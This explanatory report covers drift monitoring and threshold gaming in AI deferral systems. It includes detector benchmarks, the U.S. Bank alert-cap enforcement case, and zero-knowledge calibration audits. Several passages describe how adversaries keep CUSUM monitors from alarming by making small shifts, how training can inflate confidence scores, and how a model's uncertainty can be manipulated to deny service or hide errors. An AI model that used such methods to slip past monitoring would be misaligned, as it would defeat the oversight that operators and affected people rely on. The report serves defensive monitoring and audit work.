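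The retailer Target uses a moving baseline in a system that checks its product recommendations. An AI judge scores recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *MOSS* that a check for gradual drift compares the average score of the last 7 days with that of the last 30 and warns if the 7-day average is at least one point lower. The midpoints of these two periods are about 11.5 days apart, so if scores fell steadily by 0.03 points a day, the gap between the averages would stay at about 0.35, too small to trigger a warning, even as scores lost 3 points in 100 days. Nesen and colleagues chose the limits by judgement and leave tests of detection delay and false alarms to future work.

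Some drift-detection software has a built-in moving baseline. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers and quality-control engineers set the baseline for CUSUM differently. The researchers usually use the Page–Hinkley test, which typically compares each value with the average of all values so far. If the values drift steadily from the first day, this average moves half as fast as they do, so the test measures only half of the change.

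A moving baseline is still useful for finding abrupt changes against a background of harmless drift. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a paper on monitoring quantum communication links, therefore combines a moving baseline with a fixed one. The moving baseline cancels slow, harmless changes in the equipment, which would otherwise force the operator to raise the alarm limits. It can miss a change that builds up over a longer period than the baseline covers, but the fixed baseline eventually detects that change.

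### Gradual and abrupt drift in recent tests

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, compared a new calibration monitor, PITMonitor, with existing detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams. PITMonitor checks whether outcomes keep falling in the same places within the ranges that a model predicts. Each stream had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after its start, and the correct answers were available immediately. The delays are averages over the runs in which the detector caught the change:

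| Detector | False alarm before the change | Abrupt change (cases to alarm) | Gradual change | Three growing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

ADWIN keeps a window of recent cases and drops the older part when it differs too much from the newer part. HDDM_A and DDM looked for a rise in the share of large prediction errors. In the runs with three steps, HDDM_A detected only 52.5% of the changes and DDM 22%, so their detection delays for those runs exclude the many changes they missed.

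In Farran's gradual change, each case in a 500-case stretch is equally likely to follow the old pattern or the new one. The stream therefore shifts halfway to the new pattern at the start of the stretch and the rest of the way at the end, rather than changing steadily. ADWIN apparently needed only the first shift, since it raised an alarm after 27 cases. An alarm that early also means that the change was far larger than those in the deferral example.

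The three growing steps are closer to gradual drift, and PITMonitor took 25 times as long to detect them as it did to detect an abrupt change. PITMonitor compares each case with all earlier ones, so cases from after the change gradually become part of the reference and weaken the signal. Farran warns that after a long stable period, the signal may fade before the monitor raises an alarm.

EDDM, another detector in the comparison, tracks the distance between successive errors. Khan and Sadaoui describe it as better suited to gradual changes than DDM but sensitive to noise. With default settings, it raised a false alarm in 91% of Farran's streams.

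Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested true slopes. They took seven real datasets, shuffled them to remove any existing drift, and introduced a change at a random point in each of 50 trials. In the gradual version, the share of changed cases rose steadily from 0 to 100% over 500 to 2,500 cases. One kind of change relabelled all cases of one class, which is a conditional shift:

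| Detector | Recall, abrupt relabelling | Recall, gradual relabelling | Precision, gradual relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| ADWIN | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| SEED | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| GMA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Recall is the share of changes that a detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. GMA, a moving-average method, had perfect recall only because it raised alarms constantly. SEED, a window-based method, performed best. Most detectors had more trouble with gradual changes than abrupt ones, even though they had twice as long to find them. An alarm for a gradual change counted if it came during the transition or within a set period afterwards.

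These results probably understate how well a chart could detect gradual drift in a deferral system. The classifiers kept learning from every labelled case, so they could partly adapt to a slow change before the error rate rose much. A deployed model that doesn't learn would show the full rise.

No detector is best at every speed of drift, according to a benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations cited in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Detecting gradual drift remains an open problem where data are scarce. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists detecting gradual decline, especially in subgroups of patients, among the unsolved challenges in monitoring medical AI.

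### Freezing the reference

The simplest remedy is to keep the baseline from a period when the system worked well and never update it automatically. Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues did this in *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* (2025) for a model that detects COVID-19 from cough recordings. They measured the distance between each later batch of recordings and those from the development period, fed the distances into a modified CUSUM, and retrained the model when the CUSUM raised an alarm. The model's accuracy had declined, and retraining improved it.

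But a frozen reference also reacts to legitimate changes in the world. In one of the two cough datasets, the share of recordings from people with COVID-19 rose from 12% in the development period to 80% afterwards. A change that large could set off an alarm even if the model worked as well as before.

Suppose customers gradually buy phones with better cameras, and the deferral rate settles at 18.7% with selective risk unchanged. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 20% then raises an alarm about every ten days until someone updates the baseline. The operator should first use audits to check that selective risk hasn't risen. But a month of audits can't distinguish a selective risk of 2% from one of 2.5%, so the operator may accept a small deterioration as normal with each update. Keeping the original baseline and comparing every new one with it prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed.

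The frozen baseline also has to cover a long period, because the standard error with 25 days of data is almost as large as the fall to 19.7%.

### Several charts for different sizes of change

An operator who doesn't know how large a change will be can run several charts at once. For a fall of a quarter of σ, the best allowance is half of that, $k = 0.125$. Siegmund's approximation gives:

| One-sided CUSUM | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a fall to 19.7% | Days to detect a fall to 18.7% |
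|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ | 938 | 142 | 10 |
| $k = 0.125$, $h = 12.9$ | 938 | 82 | 15 |
| Both, with $h$ raised to 5.7 and 15.5 | at least 938 | about 100 | about 12 |

Without the higher limits, the pair could give false alarms up to twice as often as one chart. With them, the pair detects the small fall about 40 days sooner than the first chart alone, but the larger fall about two days later. This is worthwhile if small changes matter, although 100 days is still a long time to take to detect one.

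*Multi-Chart Detection Procedure for Bayesian Quickest Change-Point Detection with Unknown Post-Change Parameters* (2017) recommends running several charts as an alternative to optimal methods, which usually need far more computation. Moving averages with different memory lengths can be run together in the same way. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) tested such charts with about 500 observations between false alarms. When the mean moved by a quarter of σ and the standard deviation rose by 10%, a long-memory chart ($\lambda = 0.01$) took 71 observations to raise an alarm and a short-memory chart ($\lambda = 0.2$) took 121. When the mean moved by two σ, the long-memory chart was slower, taking 6.1 observations against 3.8.

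### Rescoring old cases

An operator can detect small changes in the system by rescoring a fixed set of test cases, without waiting for evidence to accumulate on a chart. Suppose a vendor makes ten updates, each of which raises every score by 0.001. Each update moves only about one of the 1,000 daily cases across the cutoff, too few to notice in the deferral rate. But if the operator rescores the same 1,000 old cases after each update, every score rises by 0.001, and a change in the caseload can't be the cause. The operator should compare each run with the first one, because the change from the previous run alone would look negligible.

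Rescoring takes little effort, and comparing scores doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But some models give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Guan and colleagues cite a study that repeated a radiology examination after several months and found that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, changed 25.5% of its answers. To tell how much of this is drift, an operator would also have to repeat the questions on the same day and measure the ordinary variation.

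In Grampian, however, rescoring a set of stored mammograms would not have detected the software upgrades, because the upgrades affected only images taken afterwards. Nesen and colleagues therefore propose using rescoring alongside their charts. Rescoring can show a change in the AI judge even when live scores look normal, while the charts cover live traffic between tests.

### An absolute limit on selective risk

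A fixed limit on selective risk, such as the 3% from the previous section, also guards against gradual drift, because no series of small changes can move it. If cases become so difficult that the risk exceeds 3%, the alarm is justified even though the system is no worse.

An absolute limit also catches a system that was never good enough. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses one to monitor the difference between groups in a model's rate of positive predictions. The CUSUM adds up any excess over 0.11 (the limit of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01) and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. In simulations where the difference grew steadily, this distinguished models that had never met the standard from those that had met it and later got worse. With a baseline taken from the first weeks, a bad starting level could have passed as normal. Narla presents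 the monitor as a proof of concept because the drift was simulated.

The drawback is slower detection of changes that start well below the limit. An audit chart that tests for a rise from 3% to 4%, with one false alarm a year at a true risk of 3%, takes about 36 days to detect a jump to 4%. The chart with a baseline of 2% takes 11 days. And if selective risk rises gradually to 2.9% and stays there, the system makes about 2,600 extra errors a year without exceeding the limit.

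## Deliberate manipulation of the threshold

Most of the faults so far could have happened by accident, but someone can also alter the cutoff, the scores or the cases on purpose so that people see more or fewer cases than the rule requires. This practice, called threshold gaming, is harder to monitor than ordinary drift because the person who gains from the change may also run the monitor.

### Gaming and honest retuning

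Suppose two teams each run a copy of the example system, and both lower the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.80. On the first team, the cost of a review has doubled from 5 to 10, so Chow's rule gives a new cutoff of $1 - 10/50 = 0.80$. The manager responsible for the cutoff approves the change and tells the customers. On the second team, an employee changes the setting without telling anyone, to get under the review budget before the quarter ends. For both teams, the deferral rate falls to 8% and daily errors rise from 16 to 31, so the two changes look the same on any chart.

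The two changes differ in intent, authority and disclosure, and intent is the hardest to prove. New York's financial regulator faced this problem when writing a rule for the software banks use to detect suspicious transactions. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), a law firm's note to clients, the draft would have banned changes meant "to avoid or minimize" reports to the authorities because of the number of alerts or a lack of resources. But this would also have stopped banks from adjusting a system that produced too many false alerts. The final rule dropped the ban. It requires institutions that find a need for material improvement to document what they are doing about it and keep those records available for inspection.

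Authority and disclosure are easier to check because they leave records, or a conspicuous lack of them.

### Who might do it, and why

The people who save money from fewer reviews are often not the people who lose money from more errors. Lowering the example cutoff to 0.80 removes 120 reviews a day, which saves 600, and adds 15 errors, which cost 750. A company that pays for both loses 150 a day. If a department pays for the reviews and its customers pay for the errors, the department gains 600 a day, or about 219,000 a year.

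A supplier's contract may promise that the system will decide 90% of cases automatically. If the system decides only 80%, an update that halves the chance of error it reports for each case would raise that share to 92% without improving any answers.

The people whose cases the system handles also have reasons to influence which cases reach a reviewer. A fraudster wants to avoid human review, while an applicant with an unusual but honest case may want it. Others may want to overload the reviewers. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2023 in which outside attackers made a system pass so many cases to its fallback that the system became less available or more expensive to run.

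Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model for answers that people accept without checking, its confidence scores may become inflated. The extra errors are the same whether or not this is deliberate, but it becomes gaming only if someone knows about the inflation and keeps it for their own benefit.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of anyone deliberately manipulating an AI system's confidence threshold. The evidence comes from experiments and related settings, and the closest real case involves an American bank.

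### A bank that capped its alerts

U.S. Bank used a program called SearchSpace to look for money laundering. One of its tools scored account activity each month and sent the highest-scoring accounts to investigators. The scores measured suspicion rather than confidence, but they determined which cases a person saw, as confidence scores do in a deferral system.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) alleged that the bank reviewed a fixed number of these alerts instead of every alert above a given level of risk. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. The bank also capped most of the alerts from the six busiest of its 22 other detection rules. The caps let it employ fewer investigators, and in 2012 it had 32 for more than $340 billion in assets.

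From 2007, the bank tested some of its limits by having investigators review samples of alerts just below them. In November 2011, staff concluded that between 30% and 80% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. The average was 50%, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit. If the limits had been set correctly, few of these cases would have been worth reporting. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

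A consultant later estimated that if the monthly limit had been 1,000 alerts instead of 500 between April 2006 and December 2008, the bank would have filed 561 more reports. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million for the caps and several other failings, and separately fined its former chief operational risk officer $450,000. The bank also had a warning from another case. According to the law firm King & Spalding, regulators had acted in February 2010 against Wachovia, another large bank, for capping its alerts.

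The software vendor originally recommended the fixed number of alerts. It probably began as an ordinary setting and became closer to gaming when the bank kept it despite its own test results and, according to both documents, avoided telling its regulator. The authorities didn't have to prove a bad motive, because a "willful" violation in this kind of civil case includes reckless disregard and willful blindness.

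### Would a control chart catch it?

Drift monitoring would keep deliberate manipulation of the threshold from lasting long if four conditions held, but any of them can fail. The manipulation has to change something the operator can chart, such as how many cases go to people or how many errors get through. The change has to be large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. The manipulator must also be unable to alter the data or the baseline, and someone has to act on the alarm.

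Gaming does not always move the charted statistic. Lowering the cutoff to 0.80 does, and a chart of the deferral rate raises an alarm the same day. But U.S. Bank's cap would have produced a flat chart of monthly alerts, because the bank had fixed their number in advance.

Suppose the example team likewise reviews exactly the 200 lowest-scoring cases a day, and the caseload doubles to 2,000. Under a cutoff of 0.90, 400 cases should go to people, but 200 of them now go through automatically. If one in eight of those is wrong, they add 25 errors to the 32 that the operator would expect at this volume. The number of reviews stays at 200, but an operator would notice the change by charting either the deferral rate, which falls from 20% to 10%, or the highest score that still reaches a reviewer, which falls from 0.90 to about 0.82.

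Some cases may never receive a score. U.S. Bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers in 2012. About half were for people who weren't its customers, and those transfers never entered the monitoring software. A chart of scores can't show missing cases, so the operator has to compare the number of cases in the log with an independent count, such as the number of payments in the accounts.

Someone patiently gaming the threshold can keep the movement from standing out from noise by making a small change and leaving it in place. Ramtin and colleagues prove that an adversary who knows the required time between false alarms can make a CUSUM detector take about as long to detect a change as it takes to give a false alarm, so an alarm is hardly evidence of a change.

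Staying hidden also limits the damage, because the change has to be small. Ramtin and colleagues measure damage by the size of the shift and how long it lasts before detection. In their main examples, the maximum damage grows only as the square root of the time between false alarms. An operator who makes false alarms a quarter as frequent therefore doubles the damage a hidden adversary can do.

This is reassuring only if harm is roughly proportional to the movement on the chart. If even tiny shifts do considerable harm, the damage can grow faster than the square root. The result also covers only steady shifts in independent data when false alarms are very rare. This limit doesn't apply to a gamer who produces errors with normal scores, because those errors don't move a score chart. Small changes can also cause more total errors than large ones before an alarm, as they do in gradual drift.

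Comparing each case's score with whether the system or a person decided it detects any unauthorised change to the cutoff, however small, because the comparison has no noise to mask it. This works as long as no one has falsified the log.

**The gamer doesn't control the data or the baseline.** Whether this is true depends on who the gamer is:

| Who is gaming the system | What they can alter | Where evidence remains |
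|---|---|---|
| A customer or fraudster | Their own cases | The operator's log, baseline and audits |
| A supplier | The model and its scores | The operator's own labelled cases |
| A manager at the operator | The cutoff, the log and the baseline | Records and audits outside the manager's control |
| The whole institution | All of these, and its own labels | Cases that an outside auditor has collected |

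In 2010, U.S. Bank's regulator found that the person who had validated the SearchSpace software was not independent, because he was also mainly responsible for running it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the software's manager later wrote the validation reports himself and asked a colleague to sign them, saying the colleague wasn't "validating anything".

Testing a threshold helps only if someone acts on the results. The bank's tests showed year after year that the limits were wrong. In December 2009, the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could use the tests to argue for more reviews. In 2013, employees described the caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive, and the chief compliance officer removed the references. The bank began to fix the problem only in June 2014, after questions from the regulator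 led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

The results had gone to people who would have had to fund more investigators. An alarm about a cutoff should also go to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the number of reviews.

Control charts are therefore useful against outsiders, suppliers and careless changes by staff. They offer little protection against managers who control the charts.

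### Exposing artificial uncertainty

Manipulation can also send too many cases to people. Rabanser and colleagues show that a dishonest lender could make a model artificially unsure about applicants the lender wants to turn away. Those applicants would then face a burdensome review instead of a refusal that might attract a regulator's attention.

Testing the model's accuracy doesn't expose the tampering, because the answers stay the same. In an experiment on loan repayment, accuracy was 91.7% before the tampering and 91.8% after it. But the tampering damages calibration, because cases from the targeted group get low confidence scores even though the answers are usually right.

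Suppose the example system normally gives 20 cases a day a score of about 0.60, and 12 of the answers are right, which matches the score. Tampering adds another 20 cases with the same score, of which 19 are right. Now 31 of the 40 answers are right, or 78% instead of 60%. After a week this gap is about six standard errors, too large to be chance. But averaged over all 1,000 daily cases, it adds only 0.007 to the expected calibration error. The check therefore has to measure calibration separately for each range of scores.

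If a supplier has tampered with the scores, the operator can do this check with answers it already has, because reviewers see every deferred case. An outside auditor who suspects the operator can't rely on the operator's labels and needs a reference set of cases with known answers. The operator may also refuse to hand over the model because it is a trade secret.

*Confidential Guardian* avoids this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The institution first commits to a model, so it cannot substitute another during the test. It then runs the model on the reference cases and proves that every score came from that model. The program sorts the cases into bins by score, and the institution proves that, in every bin, the gap between average score and accuracy is below a public limit. The auditor learns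 whether the model passed but nothing about its internal workings.

The proof and the calibration check are both necessary. The institution could report invented scores if it didn't have to provide the proof. But the proof shows only that the institution ran the model correctly, so the calibration check is needed to detect artificial uncertainty in the model itself.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on five datasets:

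| Data | Share of cases in the targeted group | Expected calibration error, before → after tampering | Gap in the targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 5.3% | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.03 seconds |
| Photographs of objects | 1.0% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 | under 333 seconds |
| Faces, to estimate age | 22.9% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds |
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
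| Personal income | 8.4% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |

The expected calibration error at least doubled in every experiment, but the gap in the targeted bin is a more dependable signal for an auditor. In the photographs of objects, the targeted group was 1% of cases, and changing the scores of 1% of cases can raise the expected calibration error, which is an average over all cases, by at most 0.02. It rose by almost 0.12, so either the tampering also disturbed the calibration of other cases, or the test set contained a larger share of the targeted group.

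The method takes more time and communication for larger models. On the researchers' laptop, a reference set of 1,000 loan cases would take about seven minutes and 2.8 gigabytes of communication. For 1,000 faces, the estimate is nearly four days and 1.3 terabytes. The method is practical for the small models that often handle tables of customer data, but a large language model would presumably need far more time and communication than the face model.

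The check also can't reveal anything about a group missing from the reference data. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted group from the reference set, the tampering became much harder to detect. An auditor doesn't know in advance which group to look for, so the set needs enough cases from every group that someone might have a reason to target. Collecting these cases is expensive. The institution could supply them more cheaply, but then the auditor has to trust that it hasn't picked easy ones.

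A failed check doesn't prove manipulation either, because models often become miscalibrated by accident and the method can't distinguish accidental from deliberate miscalibration. It can show that a group's scores are too low, which is a reason to investigate and to correct them whatever the cause. The institution faces the same tradeoff as the covert adversary, because milder tampering is harder to detect but also separates the targeted group less clearly from everyone else, which makes it less useful.

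Manipulation in the opposite direction should also be detectable. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that someone can manipulate uncertainty to hide errors as well as to deny service. Inflated confidence scores would produce bins where accuracy is below the average score, if the reference set has enough cases above the cutoff.

### Approvals, independent audits and separate baselines

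Most other defences are organisational. Nobody seems to have tested them experimentally on a deferral system, so the argument for them rests mainly on what went wrong where they were missing.

The simplest safeguard is a log of every change to the cutoff, with the old and new values, the reason, who requested it and who approved it. The log should cover any setting that affects whether a person sees a case. At U.S. Bank, for example, an account that triggered an alert under one of the detection rules couldn't trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious it looked. A 2013 review of three of these rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating, according to FinCEN.

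Each entry should also state the expected effect. If the team predicts that a cutoff of 0.80 will lower the deferral rate to 8% and it falls to 5%, something else has changed. Writing down the prediction beforehand makes it harder to explain away a surprise.

Approval helps only if the approver has different interests from the person asking. A manager is a poor safeguard against changes that save money in the manager's own budget, so the second signature should come from outside the department that pays for reviews. Approval also has to be quick, because people will look for ways around the process if honest retuning takes months to approve.

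Inflated scores and altered cases won't appear in a log of approved changes, so random audits matter. An independent party should draw the sample from a complete list of cases after the system has made its decisions, so that nobody can give the audited cases special treatment. With 40 audits a day, the example team could detect a doubling of selective risk in about 11 days. The same party should decide whether the audits continue, since U.S. Bank was able to end its tests when the results became inconvenient.

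Another reason to copy the bank's test is that it needed few cases. In the example system, an auditor could check 20 automatic decisions with scores just above 0.90. If the scores are calibrated, about two should be wrong. Six or more errors would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and would suggest that the cutoff is too low or the scores are inflated. This check doesn't replace the random audits, because decisions with higher scores, such as 0.98, may also be wrong.

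Someone other than the operator should also keep a copy of the original baseline and the alarm limits. Otherwise, a manager can lower the cutoff and record a new baseline, and the chart will look normal. That person should have to approve any new baseline and needs to receive the daily data directly from the system, because a genuine baseline doesn't help if the operator can edit the figures plotted against it.

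These records have to be kept for years, because FinCEN can impose penalties up to six years after a violation, and investigators reconstructed the effects of U.S. Bank's limits from data that was several years old. A monitoring platform that deletes its raw data after 30 days, like the one in the British chest X-ray study, would make such a reconstruction impossible.

### Legal duties in force

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but these requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

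The delay comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Much of the rest of the Act has applied since August 2026, but an operator can't yet rely on its high-risk rules to make a supplier keep logs or provide for human oversight.

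Financial institutions already have more specific duties, although these concern transaction monitoring and not AI confidence cutoffs as such. New York's rule (Justia copy, current to March 2024) requires policies to ensure that changes to the monitoring program are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". It also requires enough funding to run the program and qualified people to test it.

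FinCEN's 2018 findings list the minimum that federal rules against money laundering require of US banks: internal controls, a person responsible for daily compliance, staff training, and testing by an outside party or suitably independent employees. In FinCEN's view, the law also requires the compliance officer to have enough authority, time and resources to do the job, so a bank can't meet its obligations by cutting the number of alerts to fit the staff it has.

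Operators outside finance can adopt the same duties by contract. A customer of a document-processing service could require notice of every change to the model or the cutoff, access to the scores and decisions, and the right to have an independent auditor draw the sample.
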